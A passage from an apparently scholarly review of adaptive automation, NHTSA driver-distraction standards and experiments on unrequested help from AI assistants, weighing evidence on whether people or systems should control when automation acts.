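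Switching automation on at the right moments can still help. In a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise, military air traffic controllers used a tool that suggested descent paths. Their pupils and heart rates indicated less strain when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

In 2007, Parasuraman and colleagues tested automation triggered by poor performance. Participants supervised an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. In one condition, software took over identifying the aircraft's targets at a set point in the mission. In another, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Participants did better in both conditions than when working manually, and they detected changes better when the help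 depended on their performance. Their answers to questions about which enemy units posed the greatest threat, which played no part in triggering the help, showed the same pattern. This second measure matters because the researchers used change detection both to trigger the help and to judge it, so that result alone could mislead.

### Experiments that disagree

Those two studies compared adaptive automation with static automation, so they do not show whether the system or the person should do the switching. Experiments on that question have produced conflicting results.

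Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, had people do three flight-related tasks at once: monitoring instruments, managing resources and keeping a target on track. The tracking task switched between automatic and manual control. The first of two experiments had 40 undergraduates. For half of them, software used brain activity recorded by scalp electrodes to estimate how engaged they were, updating the estimate every two seconds, and switched the tracking task accordingly. Each of the other participants received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. This design, called yoking, separates the benefit of getting help at the right moment from the benefit of getting help at all.

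The well-timed switches did not significantly improve performance, but they did improve situation awareness among people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to trust automation too much. In the second experiment, half of the participants could press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds, and the others again received a partner's sequence of switches. The people with the button did worse at managing resources and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed it most also did worse at tracking.

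When the researchers compared the two experiments, people reported less workload with the brain-signal system than with the button, and were more aware of the instrument settings. The second difference needs some caution because an earlier manuscript of the study, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, reports a significant difference between the systems only in workload. The comparison is also between separate experiments. The better evidence comes from within the second experiment, where yoked partners got identical automation and differed only in whether they had to decide when to use it. Those who had to decide were at a disadvantage. But each button press turned the automation on for only ten seconds, so keeping it on for a minute took six presses.

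A 2012 experiment with a simulated process plant had different results. After three hours of training, 36 participants each worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise. The automation switched in response to critical events for one group and in response to poor performance for another, while the third group switched it themselves. None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance, although with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants who controlled the switching managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation responded to poor performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. Johnson (2025) suggests in *Teaming With Technology* that people may take a switch triggered by poor performance as a correction. An assistant that steps in because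 its user has been slow to answer emails could have the same effect.

User control was a burden in one experiment and slightly beneficial in the other. One group of researchers compared the button with a system that tracked brain activity, while the other compared human switching with cruder triggers. The buttons and tasks also differed. Neither experiment supports a general claim that people or machines are better at deciding when to switch.

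Who switches the automation on or off may also matter less than what it does once it is on. In a 2004 study of a dynamic control task, Kaber and Endsley varied the level of automation and whether it changed during the task. Feigh and colleagues report that the level was the main influence on performance, and that the best level depended on the outcome measured. According to Johnson, adding periods of adaptive automation mainly helped with a second task, monitoring. Kaber and Endsley's study is one of two in the 2014 meta-analysis in which more automation went with better situation awareness, so the usual trade-off has exceptions.

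The newest experiment separates detecting that someone needs help from authorising a switch in automation, two decisions that the earlier experiments combined. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators in four sessions each. Software estimated each pilot's workload throughout. It imposed the switch in some sessions and needed the pilot's consent in others. The researchers also varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why.

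Pilots understood the situation considerably better across voluntary switches than forced ones, and this was the largest effect in the experiment. With voluntary switches, they also trusted the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking on tasks it was handling. The explanations raised workload, and pilots understood and predicted the situation better without them. Overall, pilots did best with voluntary switches and a plain display, and worst with forced switches and a detailed one.

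A voluntary switch in this experiment resembles an offer from an assistant, since the software detects that help might be useful and the person decides whether to accept it. The result favours offers over unrequested actions, even for skilled people under pressure. But the pilots were agreeing to hand over a task with a known purpose, whereas people who accept a recommended target or a drafted reply are agreeing to a conclusion the machine has already reached. The pilots' choice was closer to answering "Shall I deal with the landlord?" than "Shall I accept the landlord's offer?", which already proposes a specific decision.

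Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, studied people who used an automated adviser to control unmanned vehicles. Seeing more of the adviser's reasoning helped them judge when to follow its advice, but letting them choose how much to see did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. Explanations are probably more useful to someone weighing a single recommendation, such as a tenant deciding about a lease, who usually has time to read a paragraph, than to a pilot handling several tasks at once.

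### What the latest reviews add

Johnson combined 35 studies published between 2000 and August 2025 and expressed the results as standardised differences, where 0.5 means that the average person with flexible automation did better than about 69% of people without it. The estimates were 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for safety and handling failures, 0.50 for lower workload and about 0.40 for trust. Systems that responded to the operator's state did best, followed by those that responded to events, and those that responded to poor performance did worst.

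These figures suggest that flexible automation can avoid some of the trade-off in the 2014 meta-analysis. They do not show whether the system or the user should control it, because Johnson counted switching by either as adaptive and compared both, as one group, against static or manual control. There are also reasons to treat the estimates as rough. Johnson describes tests for how much the studies disagreed but gives no figures from them. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which is surprising because researchers measured these outcomes in such different ways.

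None of the review's 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. This is a serious gap when someone may use an assistant every day for years.

In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed aviation research from 2013 to 2023 and drew recommendations from it without pooling results. They stress that pilots need to keep track of the situation when control passes between them and the automation, and recommend clear explanations of what the automation is doing. An experiment from their laboratory a year later suggests that explanations can also interfere, so this recommendation now needs limits on when and how much to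 explain.

### Should people control the switch?

The dispute over adaptive and adaptable automation is partly about values. Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, favours letting people control when automation changes and places this approach at the forefront of work on human-machine teams. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, had made a similar case by comparing the use of automation to delegation between people. A good manager can delegate all or part of a job, say how to do it, and decide how closely to supervise. They argue that automation should offer the same flexibility, and that people who delegate in this way will understand the situation better, rely on the automation more accurately and accept it more readily.

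Predictability strongly supports this view. A person who has just handed over a task knows who is doing it. When the system takes over or hands back tasks by itself, the person must also keep track of the system, and may assume it is still handling something it has handed back. For example, if the assistant leaves a landlord's message for the tenant to answer, but the tenant believes the assistant will answer it, the tenant may miss Friday's deadline even though either of them could have met it alone.

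The usual reply is that choosing when to switch adds work when people have the least capacity for it. De Greef and Arciszewski argue that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the extra task. The best evidence for this reply comes from the yoked participants in Bailey and colleagues' second experiment. People may also use automation too little if they have to start it themselves. Bailey and colleagues' earlier manuscript cites research in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could have automated a task.

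But some of the work of switching remains even when the system decides. In three experiments with 40 participants each, workload stayed higher for a while after a task moved between manual and automatic control. People need time to adjust whether they or the system start the change, so frequent switching is a poor idea.

A compromise is to let people decide in advance, when they are less busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that lets operators specify before a mission when the automation should take over, as the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did for helicopter crews. They recommend that during the mission the system either ask permission or announce that it will act unless someone overrides it. They make an exception for emergencies that threaten the crew, when the system may act at once.

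A user might set a rule in advance that the assistant answers suppliers' questions about delivery dates during a busy week but leaves those about prices alone. This keeps the user in control without requiring dozens of decisions, although it works only for situations the user thought of. Announcing an action and waiting for an objection is more doubtful, because a tenant who is asleep or on a plane will not see the announcement, whereas a crew at their stations probably will. An assistant that takes the tenant's silence as consent would repeat the mistake in the Friday lunch example.

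### From trained operators to people with assistants

The case for letting a system take over rests largely on urgency. Pilots and naval officers may have seconds to respond and several other things to do, so asking them can do more harm than a wrong guess. Most of what a personal assistant handles can wait an hour. When there is time to ask, the main argument against letting people decide when to turn automation on or off is much weaker, and the remaining drawback is the number of questions they have to answer.

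Assistant users also get less training, which makes the findings on lost awareness more worrying for assistants. Participants in the process-plant experiment spent three hours learning one simulation, and pilots learn which warnings their aircraft suppresses and when, but few people study how their assistant decides which emails to hide. If trained operators follow bad recommendations and lose track of what a machine is doing, untrained users probably will too, although they face less pressure and can often check a decision the next day.

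Assistants also fail differently from the automation in the recovery experiments, which stopped working and left the operator to take over. An assistant is more likely to produce a polite, well-written message with the wrong content, and the user may never learn of it. The experiments with wrong advice are therefore a better guide than those with breakdowns. Even their tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could count errors, whereas whether a tenant should accept a higher rent depends on what the tenant cares about.

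Specialists also dispute how well the theory fits work outside the laboratory. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study real workplaces more. Most experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students as participants, so the size of an effect in a simulator is weak evidence of its size in someone's inbox. The distinction between giving facts and recommending a choice has better support because it appeared across different tasks and kinds of failure.

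These experiments measure losses in two parts of agency. People knew less about the situation and the options open to them, and they were less able to take control when they needed to. People who did their own switching were more confident, but this is separate from those losses because they performed no better.

The simulator experiments could not test whether automation changes people's goals, because the researchers assigned the goals. Someone who followed a bad recommendation and attacked the wrong unit still wanted to attack the right one, and would have recognized the mistake on seeing the correct answer. If a tenant who wanted to bargain over the rent lost interest after months of being offered ready-made acceptances, an experiment with assigned goals could not detect that change.

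## Driver distraction standards and the studies behind them

Researchers can count mistakes in a simulator because they assign the goals. Road safety agencies have a similar advantage on real roads, because they can assume that drivers want to avoid crashing. This helped them turn distraction, a harm that at first seems as vague as loss of agency, into a limit that car makers can test against. NHTSA (2013), the American road safety agency, did so in voluntary guidelines for the screens and controls built into cars. The guidelines limit how long a task may draw a driver's eyes from the road, specify two ways to measure this, and list functions that should not work while someone is driving.

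### The evidence on glances

In 2010, American police reported a distracted driver in 899,000 crashes, 17% of all they recorded. Distraction can be visual (looking away), manual (taking a hand off the wheel) or mental (thinking about something else). NHTSA chose to measure looking away because the evidence linking it to crashes was the strongest. It also considered measures such as how well drivers keep to their lane, but found no established link between those and crash risk.

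The evidence came from naturalistic driving studies, in which people drive as usual while cameras and sensors record them. For the 100-Car Study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute installed this equipment in 100 cars around Washington, DC, and recorded 241 drivers over about 2 million miles in 2003 and 2004. Researchers then compared what drivers did around crashes and near-crashes with what they did in ordinary driving.

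The comparison gives an odds ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers were using a screen in 10% of the moments before an incident but only 2% of ordinary moments. The odds of screen use are 10 to 90 before an incident and 2 to 98 otherwise, and dividing the first by the second gives about 5.4. A ratio of 1 means the activity is no riskier than average driving.

In this study and an analysis of 203 truck and bus drivers, the ratios for different activities ranged from 0.4 to 23.2. Activities that needed the eyes and hands but little thought had the highest ratios. The 2-second limit is based on the finding that risk rose substantially when drivers looked away for more than 2 seconds in a 6-second period.

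Despite the many miles driven, the 100-Car Study recorded only 82 crashes, including minor ones, so its results rest heavily on near-crashes. Police reports covered just 15 of the crashes. The study recruited many young and high-mileage drivers in order to see more incidents. Drivers also choose when to look away. If they mostly do so on quiet roads, the ratios understate how dangerous it would be in heavy traffic. Still, looking away almost certainly raises the risk of a crash, because a driver who is looking at a screen cannot see the car ahead braking.

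### Radio tuning as the reference task

The crash studies showed that looking away from the road is dangerous, but they did not establish how much is too much. NHTSA acknowledged that experts did not generally agree on an absolute threshold, so it adopted a relative one from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group whose own guidelines dated from 2006. The relative threshold was that no new task should be more distracting than tuning a radio by hand.

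Drivers had tuned radios for decades, and the public accepted it. It was also among the more demanding tasks on older equipment and appeared in crash records, so people knew it carried some risk. Choosing it as the reference task meant that new technology should be no more distracting than a task people already tolerated.

NHTSA then measured that level. In a simulator, 90 people tuned the radio of a 2010 Toyota Prius. On their first attempt, 85% of them looked away from the road for a total of 11.97 seconds or less. In tests by the Virginia Tech institute, 43 people drove real cars on a test road, and the figure was 12.1 seconds. NHTSA set the limit at 12 seconds. It used the 85th percentile, a common standard in traffic engineering, because a limit based on the average would have allowed tasks that many drivers find much harder.

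The Alliance had started from the same reference task and arrived at 20 seconds. It had taken the 85th percentile for the length of a glance from one study of the 1980s (1.9 seconds, rounded up to 2) and the 85th percentile for the number of glances from another (9.4, rounded up to 10), and multiplied them. But even someone who needs ten glances is very unlikely to make all ten of them long. NHTSA recalculated the total by combining a high value for one quantity with an average for the other:

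- 1.10 seconds × 9.4 glances = 10.3 seconds
- 1.44 seconds × 9.4 glances = 13.5 seconds
- 1.90 seconds × 6.9 glances = 13.1 seconds

The average of the three is 12.3 seconds, close to NHTSA's direct measurement. The agency concluded that a statistical error caused the whole difference between the two limits.

Car makers still objected. Toyota wanted evidence that cutting the limit by 40% would make driving safer. The Alliance pointed out that the 85th percentile for tuning a radio was 8.1 seconds in one tested car and 17.6 seconds in another, so a different mix of cars would have produced a different limit. NHTSA replied that nobody had proposed a more representative mix. That reply is fair but incomplete, because the spread shows that "tuning a radio" covers several different tasks, some twice as demanding as others.

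Safety groups objected that the limit was too loose. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted built-in devices that at least did not measurably increase risk. NHTSA answered that banning everything riskier than plain driving could backfire, because drivers who could not use a navigation screen might turn to paper maps, and drivers with nothing to do might become drowsy.

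Richard Young, a professor who commented on the draft, questioned the choice of radio tuning as the reference task, since people sometimes look at the radio for well over 2 seconds while tuning it. New analyses of the 100-Car data had found that a single long glance just before an incident was more strongly associated with crashes than total time looking away. NHTSA kept limits on both glance length and total time. The 12-second figure is therefore a careful measurement of how distracting radio tuning was, and nobody has shown that driving becomes unsafe just past 12 seconds.

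### How the two tests work

Both tests use 24 drivers who have never used the device, with six in each of four age groups and equal numbers of men and women. They practise each task until they feel comfortable with it.

In the simulator test, the driver follows another car at a steady 50 miles per hour on a straight, flat road, staying about 70 metres behind it. The experimenter says "begin", the driver carries out the task once, and an eye tracker or a video camera records every glance away from the road. The task passes if at least 21 of the 24 drivers meet each of three limits:

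- no more than 15% of the driver's glances away from the road, rounded up to a whole number, last longer than 2 seconds
- the driver's average glance lasts 2 seconds or less
- the driver's glances add up to 12 seconds or less

The rounding allows some glances over 2 seconds, though people often summarise the criterion as a ban on them. NHTSA (2014) added a table to make this clear. A driver who makes two to six glances may have one over 2 seconds, a driver who makes seven to 13 may have two, and a driver who makes 14 to 20 may have three.

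Suppose a driver picks a restaurant from a list on the screen with two glances of 2.4 seconds and six of 1.1 seconds. The glances total 11.4 seconds and average 1.4, and two long glances are allowed, so the driver meets all three limits. One more glance of 1.1 seconds would bring the total to 12.5, over the 12-second limit. A driver who makes three glances of 2.1 seconds and five of 1 second stays within the total, at 11.3 seconds, but has one long glance too many.

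The pass rule is less strict than it looks because it applies to each limit separately. A task could pass even if three drivers failed one limit, three others failed another and three more failed the last. With only 24 drivers, the result also depends on chance. If exactly 85% of all drivers can finish a task within 12 seconds of looking away, as with the reference task, there is about a 50% chance that at least 21 of 24 randomly chosen drivers will do so. A borderline design could therefore fail one test and pass a repeat with different drivers.

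The other test uses goggles instead of a simulator. The driver sits in a vehicle or a mock-up, and the goggles switch between clear and opaque every 1.5 seconds to imitate glancing back and forth between the screen and the road. The driver's hands can keep working while the goggles are opaque. Each driver does the task five times, and the task passes if at least 21 of the 24 drivers average 12 seconds or less with the goggles clear, which is eight clear periods. NHTSA first proposed 9 seconds, but raised the limit when its research showed that time with the goggles clear closely matches time looking away from the road in a simulator. The goggles are cheap and simple, but the test cannot show whether a design leads people to take long glances, because the goggles cut off every glance at 1.5 seconds.

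### Functions locked out whatever the test result

A lockout makes a function unavailable under stated conditions, such as while a car is moving. NHTSA recommends one for any task that fails the test. It also recommends locking out some functions without testing them:

- typing messages or browsing the internet by hand
- video unrelated to driving
- most photographs and graphics
- text that scrolls by itself
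- text from books, periodicals, web pages, social media, advertisements and messages

Exceptions include reversing cameras, simple maps and small pictures that help a driver choose an album. A car with an automatic gearbox counts as being driven whenever the engine is on and the car is out of Park, so the lockouts also apply at a red light.

NHTSA had different reasons for different items. Texting at the wheel was already illegal in many places, and video cannot be timed because watching has no natural end. NHTSA's draft allowed small amounts of typing and reading, counted in characters, but the final version dropped those allowances for messages and web pages.

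The 12-second limit applies separately to each task, even when the device suggests the next one. NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* gives the example of a driver who chooses a restaurant on the navigation screen and then gets an offer to book a table. Choosing and booking have different goals, so they count as two tasks, each with its own 12 seconds. If the system then suggests parking and messaging a friend, the driver could spend 48 seconds looking away without any task breaking the limit. NHTSA recognised that a mildly distracting task can become as risky as a harder one if drivers do it often, but it set no limit for a whole journey.

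Two of its general principles partly make up for this. Drivers should be able to interrupt any task, and the driver, not the device, should control the pace of the interaction. An offer that disappears after five seconds would go against both.

### Phones, speech and the position in 2026

NHTSA planned guidelines for built-in equipment first, then phones and other portable devices, and finally speech. In December 2016, it proposed the guidelines for phones (NHTSA, 2016). It cited a study in which sending or receiving a text on a hand-held phone took drivers' eyes off the road for 23 seconds on average, nearly twice the limit for built-in tasks. NHTSA recommended that phones connect easily to the car, so that drivers would use the car's own screen and its lockouts. Phones that are not connected should have a Driver Mode, a simplified display that meets the same limits.

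NHTSA wanted Driver Mode to switch on by itself, but a phone in a moving car may belong to a passenger. The agency accepted that the technology for telling drivers from passengers was not yet reliable, so it allowed manual activation in the meantime. That leaves the decision to the driver, who may be reluctant to give up the phone.

NHTSA never finalised the proposal and has not published the guidelines for speech. In 2026 it was still planning the research. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction* (2026) describes a study of Apple CarPlay and Android Auto, which show phone apps on a car's screen. Up to 56 people will do six to nine tasks with the shuttered goggles, and 72 will do some of the same tasks while driving on a closed track in Utah. A separate NHTSA notice covers voice commands and the mental load they impose, and NHTSA (2026)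 proposes an experiment on how different versions of a driving mode affect attention. In *CR Comments on NHTSA RFC Re Personal Electronic Devices* (2026), Consumer Reports supports the phone research but notes that its tasks and measures of mental load overlap with those in the voice study.

Thirteen years after the guidelines came out, the evidence on whether production cars meet them is still patchy. In NHTSA's radio tests, the reference task would probably have failed the test based on it in the car where the 85th percentile was 17.6 seconds. In 2017 David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah tested 30 new cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, and found that 23 of them placed high or very high demands on drivers. Entering a destination took 40 seconds on average. That figure includes time spent looking at the road, so it makes a breach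 of the 12-second limit likely but doesn't prove one. The results of the CarPlay study should be easier to interpret, because it uses NHTSA's procedure.

### European rules

European authorities have relied less on testing individual tasks. The European Commission's Statement of Principles, last updated in 2008, recommends displays that a driver can take in with a few brief glances and interactions that the driver can interrupt and pace. Its principles resemble NHTSA's but set no numerical limits, so they are easier to apply to new kinds of device and much harder for a device to fail.

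More recent European rules cover systems that monitor the driver. Euro NCAP, the programme that awards cars safety stars, gives credit for systems that detect when a driver looks away for too long. EU law has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The table compares the main limits.

| Rule | What it applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA guidelines | Design of a task | 12 seconds of looking away in total, with few glances over 2 seconds |
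| Alliance guidelines | Design of a task | 20 seconds in total, with glances of up to 2 seconds |
| Japanese car makers' guidelines | Design of a task | 8 seconds in total for the average driver |
| European Statement of Principles | Design of a display | A few brief glances |
| Euro NCAP driver monitoring | The driver's behaviour | Detection of one glance of 3 seconds, or 10 seconds of glances within 30 |
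| EU distraction warnings | The driver's behaviour | Warning after 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at lower speeds |

The figures for drivers' behaviour look looser because they are used to trigger warnings, and a warning after every 2-second glance would annoy careful drivers until they switched it off. Monitoring catches distraction from any source, including a phone or dropped food, but it warns drivers only after they have looked away, and it puts the burden on them even when a badly designed screen is to blame. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols partly address this by rewarding physical controls for basic functions such as indicators, wipers and hazard lights.

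### Speech and the timing of unrequested messages

A driver talking to an assistant can watch the road the whole time and still miss what is happening on it. NHTSA's guidelines don't cover speech, partly because mental distraction was harder to measure.

In the naturalistic studies, truck drivers talking on a hands-free phone were less likely than average to have a crash or near-crash. NHTSA suggested that conversation keeps bored drivers alert. But some of those truckers were on long night drives where drowsiness was a particular danger, and they were talking to people. A driver repeating a command to a system that keeps mishearing it may get less benefit and more strain.

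Experiments with voice systems have been less reassuring. In research for the AAA Foundation in 2015, Strayer and colleagues had drivers use the voice commands in ten new cars while responding to a signal. Slower responses indicate that the driver's mind is busy. With the most demanding systems, this effect lasted up to 27 seconds after drivers had finished using them, which a count of glances would have missed. However, slow responses to a signal have a much weaker link to crash risk than glances do. NHTSA plans to use a similar task alongside eye tracking on its test track, which may help connect the two kinds of evidence.

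Making a device easier to use can also lead people to use it more. In a naturalistic study that NHTSA cited in 2016, calls made while driving lasted 3 minutes on average with hand-held phones and almost 5 minutes with portable hands-free sets. People may choose a hands-free set when they expect to talk for a while, so these figures do not show that the sets made calls longer. The difference is still a reason to measure total use as well as the demands of a single task. Drivers might spend more of a journey talking to a spoken assistant that is easy to answer than to an awkward one.

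Neither of NHTSA's tests accounts for timing. The experimenter decides when the task begins, and the simulated road is always straight and calm, whereas an unrequested message might arrive as the driver is joining a motorway. Two studies on real roads have examined when drivers would accept such messages.

In *Is Now A Good Time?*, Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019) repeatedly asked 63 drivers during a 50-minute drive whether it was a good time to take in information unrelated to driving. They collected 2,734 answers and matched them with video and data from the car. The kind of data cars already record improved predictions of when drivers would say yes. But some cases depended on things these data do not capture, such as what the driver was doing or what was happening around the car.

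Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupting Drivers for Interactions*, had a navigation app give 29 drivers spoken tasks on real roads. They defined a good moment to interrupt by several criteria, not just the driver's willingness, and trained a model to recognise such moments from sensor data. The model was right 74% of the time, which is useful for suggestions that can wait, but an assistant relying on it would misjudge about one moment in four.

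Both studies support giving an assistant the option to wait, as *When2Talk* does. They provide less evidence about whether the message was worth hearing. A driver who agrees that now is a good time has agreed only to listen, which doesn't authorize the assistant to act, for example by booking a table. A driver's willingness to listen also doesn't reliably show that it is safe, because people absorbed in a conversation may not notice what they have missed. Asking for permission is an interruption too, so an assistant that asks before every message may save very little attention.

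### How far the analogy goes

Four parts of the driving standards could in principle apply to assistants, though not equally well: a reference task, a fixed budget, a pass test and lockouts.

A reference task is attractive because it avoids having to decide how much harm is too much, which NHTSA could not do. A regulator could require AI assistants to take no more agency from users than some familiar arrangement does. A good human assistant is the obvious candidate, but people give human assistants very different amounts of freedom. Some executives let an assistant refuse invitations in their name, while others would be furious if one did. No arrangement has been accepted as long or as widely as radio tuning had been, and even radio tuning varied twofold between cars.

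A deeper problem with a budget is that no measure of an assistant's influence tracks harm as simply as time looking away from the road tracks crash risk. NHTSA did not know the exact relationship between looking away and crash risk, but it argued that it didn't need to, because more time looking away means more risk. More unrequested actions by an assistant, however, can mean less control or just less paperwork, and a larger shift in what users choose can be more welcome than a smaller one, as with the television refund. Interruptions are the exception, since each one takes some attention whatever its content, so an attention budget is the easiest of the driving limits to copy. But it would only protect people's concentration, and an assistant could stay well within it while declining a friend's invitation without telling the user.

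A crash also harms other people who never agreed to the risk, which justifies limits even on drivers who would accept it for themselves. When an assistant takes a decision away from its user, the loss falls mainly on the user, who may be glad not to have to decide. Limits on what assistants decide for users therefore have to leave more room for consent, except where the assistant's actions affect others.

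Lockouts carry over better because they do not depend on a measurement. NHTSA locked out video because the agency could not time it. A rule that an assistant may never sign a lease unasked would work the same way. But a lockout needs a condition that software can detect reliably. A car can detect whether it is in Park, and an assistant can detect when it is about to send a payment, but it has no comparable sensor for whether its user is upset or has stopped reading the requests. The 2016 proposal had this problem with telling drivers from passengers, which is a much simpler distinction.

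The pass test offers the most practical lessons. It uses people who do not know the product and requires nearly all of them to succeed, so good results for most users cannot hide serious trouble for the rest. A test of assistants could similarly check whether 21 of 24 new users can say what the assistant did and stop it. But a driver does each task only once in the simulator, or five times with the goggles. That is enough to measure glances, but it would not reveal a habit of accepting whatever the assistant proposes, which might take months to form. Testing each task separately would also repeat the weakness in the restaurant example, where every offer starts a new 12 seconds. An assistant could pass on each offer even if its offers together planned the user's whole evening.

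## Experiments on unrequested help from AI assistants

In the driving studies, researchers asked drivers only whether it was a good time to listen. In experiments with AI assistants, researchers give people unrequested help, or ask them to imagine it, and record whether they accept it, how much work they get done and how they feel about the help. Research on help between colleagues suggests that people can take offence at help even when it is good and well timed.

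### Help as a threat to self-image

Someone who tells a colleague "let me do that for you" without being asked may mean well, but the offer implies that the colleague isn't coping. According to self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as competent and independent, and they react defensively to anything that challenges this view, for example by refusing the help or thinking less of the helper. Requested help is easier to accept because the person has already decided to ask, and because it fits the ordinary exchange of favours at work.

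Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether people react to AI in the same way. They used vignettes, short written scenes that participants imagine themselves in. In their first experiment, 761 full-time American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, while others imagined that a message offering help popped up as they worked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and said how willing they would be to accept the help and use the helper again.

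| Helper | Average threat, requested help | Average threat, unrequested help | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 0.2 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from either helper, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague as for ChatGPT. For ChatGPT the increase was small, and whether participants had asked for the help explained less than 1% of the variation in threat. ChatGPT's help was more threatening than the colleague's only when participants had requested it. When the help was unrequested, the two did not differ significantly. The claim in the paper's abstract that AI help was more threatening than human help omits this condition. Harari and Amir suggest that people are comfortable asking a colleague for help because they expect to return the favour, and that they lack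 this comfort with a machine.

Participants were also less willing to accept ChatGPT's help, and less inclined to use it again, when they hadn't asked for it. Both ratings fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Threat seems to explain only part of this. Each extra point of threat went with 0.42 points less willingness, so the 0.33-point increase in threat would lower willingness by about 0.14 points, roughly a quarter of the actual 0.52-point fall. Other factors, such as annoyance at being interrupted or doubt that ChatGPT understood the job, could explain the rest. Even that quarter is uncertain, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help but not the feeling of threat, and they measured threat and willingness in the same questionnaire. Someone who dislikes AI assistants might report both more threat and less willingness.

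### Offering and providing

If unrequested help bothers people because it takes away some of their control, asking first should make it bother them less. Harari and Amir tested this in a preregistered second experiment with 571 workers. The helper this time was PPointAI, a fictional PowerPoint add-on. One group imagined asking it for help. Another received an offer of help that ended by asking whether PPointAI should proceed. The third received a message with a draft presentation attached, which PPointAI had already made using their data. The researchers call this last version "providing".

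The average threat was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the finished draft. Asking before drafting therefore did not measurably reduce threat. With about 190 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an advantage of up to about 0.2 points for the offer, but a large one is unlikely.

This is weaker evidence against asking permission than it first appears, because the finished draft changes nothing until the worker decides to use it. Preparing the draft is like filling in the refund form in the television example without sending it. PPointAI did not email the slides to the client. The offer also made more work for the user, who had to upload the data and answer a question, whereas the draft was ready to open. The experiment shows that unrequested help can still offend when it is phrased as a question. It does not show whether people want to approve acts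 with real consequences, because the vignettes did not include any.

Participants also never saw the draft, so a good one could not change their minds. They imagined a single message from a helper they had no history with, and they reported what they would do, which often differs from what people actually do. A worker who dislikes the idea of PPointAI might be glad of it just before a deadline, or might tolerate the first pop-up but come to hate them after many more. The task probably matters too. Harari and Amir suggest that the same person could welcome unrequested help with cooking but resent it with writing, if writing is closer to that person's sense of self.

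The researchers propose several remedies they have not tested, including wording suggestions as additions to the user's own draft and praising the work before correcting it. The first seems harmless. Praise is more doubtful, because a compliment that appears regardless of the slides' quality gives the user no reason to accept the suggestion. Such praise would be a clear case of what Klenk calls careless influence.

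### More code, more interruptions

In programming experiments, participants get real help with real work. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made unrequested suggestions. The second assistant waited until the student had paused for 5 seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or exchange. It then showed a few one-sentence summaries of its suggestions, which the student could open, copy or ignore. If the code produced an error, the assistant suggested a fix immediately.

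Each student used one of three designs. In one, the assistant only made suggestions. In another, it could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code, and the student could accept all, some or none of the changes. The third made suggestions more persistently, waiting 5 seconds instead of 20 and offering five suggestions at a time instead of three. The researchers measured output by how many automated tests the code passed.

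| Design | Increase in tests passed over ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changes | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

All three gains were statistically significant, but with standard errors of 5 to 6 points, they don't differ reliably from one another. Students' preferences did differ reliably. Students got more done with the persistent assistant than with ordinary chat, so a company that looked only at tests passed would have considered it a success, but the students found it distracting and annoying.

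The comparison with ordinary chat has a serious weakness, because the ordinary assistant could not see the student's code. Students had to paste in the relevant part and describe the problem, and one called the assistant "pretty useless" for lack of context. Some of the gain may therefore come from the assistant's access to the code rather than its initiative. An assistant that could read the code but waited for a request would have been a fairer comparison. The comparison between the calm and persistent designs avoids this problem but has a smaller one. Chen and colleagues changed the waiting time, the number of suggestions and the instructions to the model together, so the irritation may not be due to timing alone.

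Several students also said the assistant raised points they would not have thought to ask about, which gives some support to the argument that people can't ask about what they don't know is missing. In the tasks that involved building a larger system, 33% of students wrote their own tests when the assistant made unprompted suggestions, compared with 13% when it didn't. The instructions had already told everyone to write tests, so the assistant was partly reminding them.

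Some tasks also told students to think up a new feature. Of the 69 suggestions that students formally accepted, 18 proposed new functionality, tying with fixes for hidden bugs as the most common kind. Because the experiment was scored by tests, every accepted idea looks like help, even though inventing a feature was one of the few times students could set their own goal. The researchers had no way to tell what students would have invented without the assistant.

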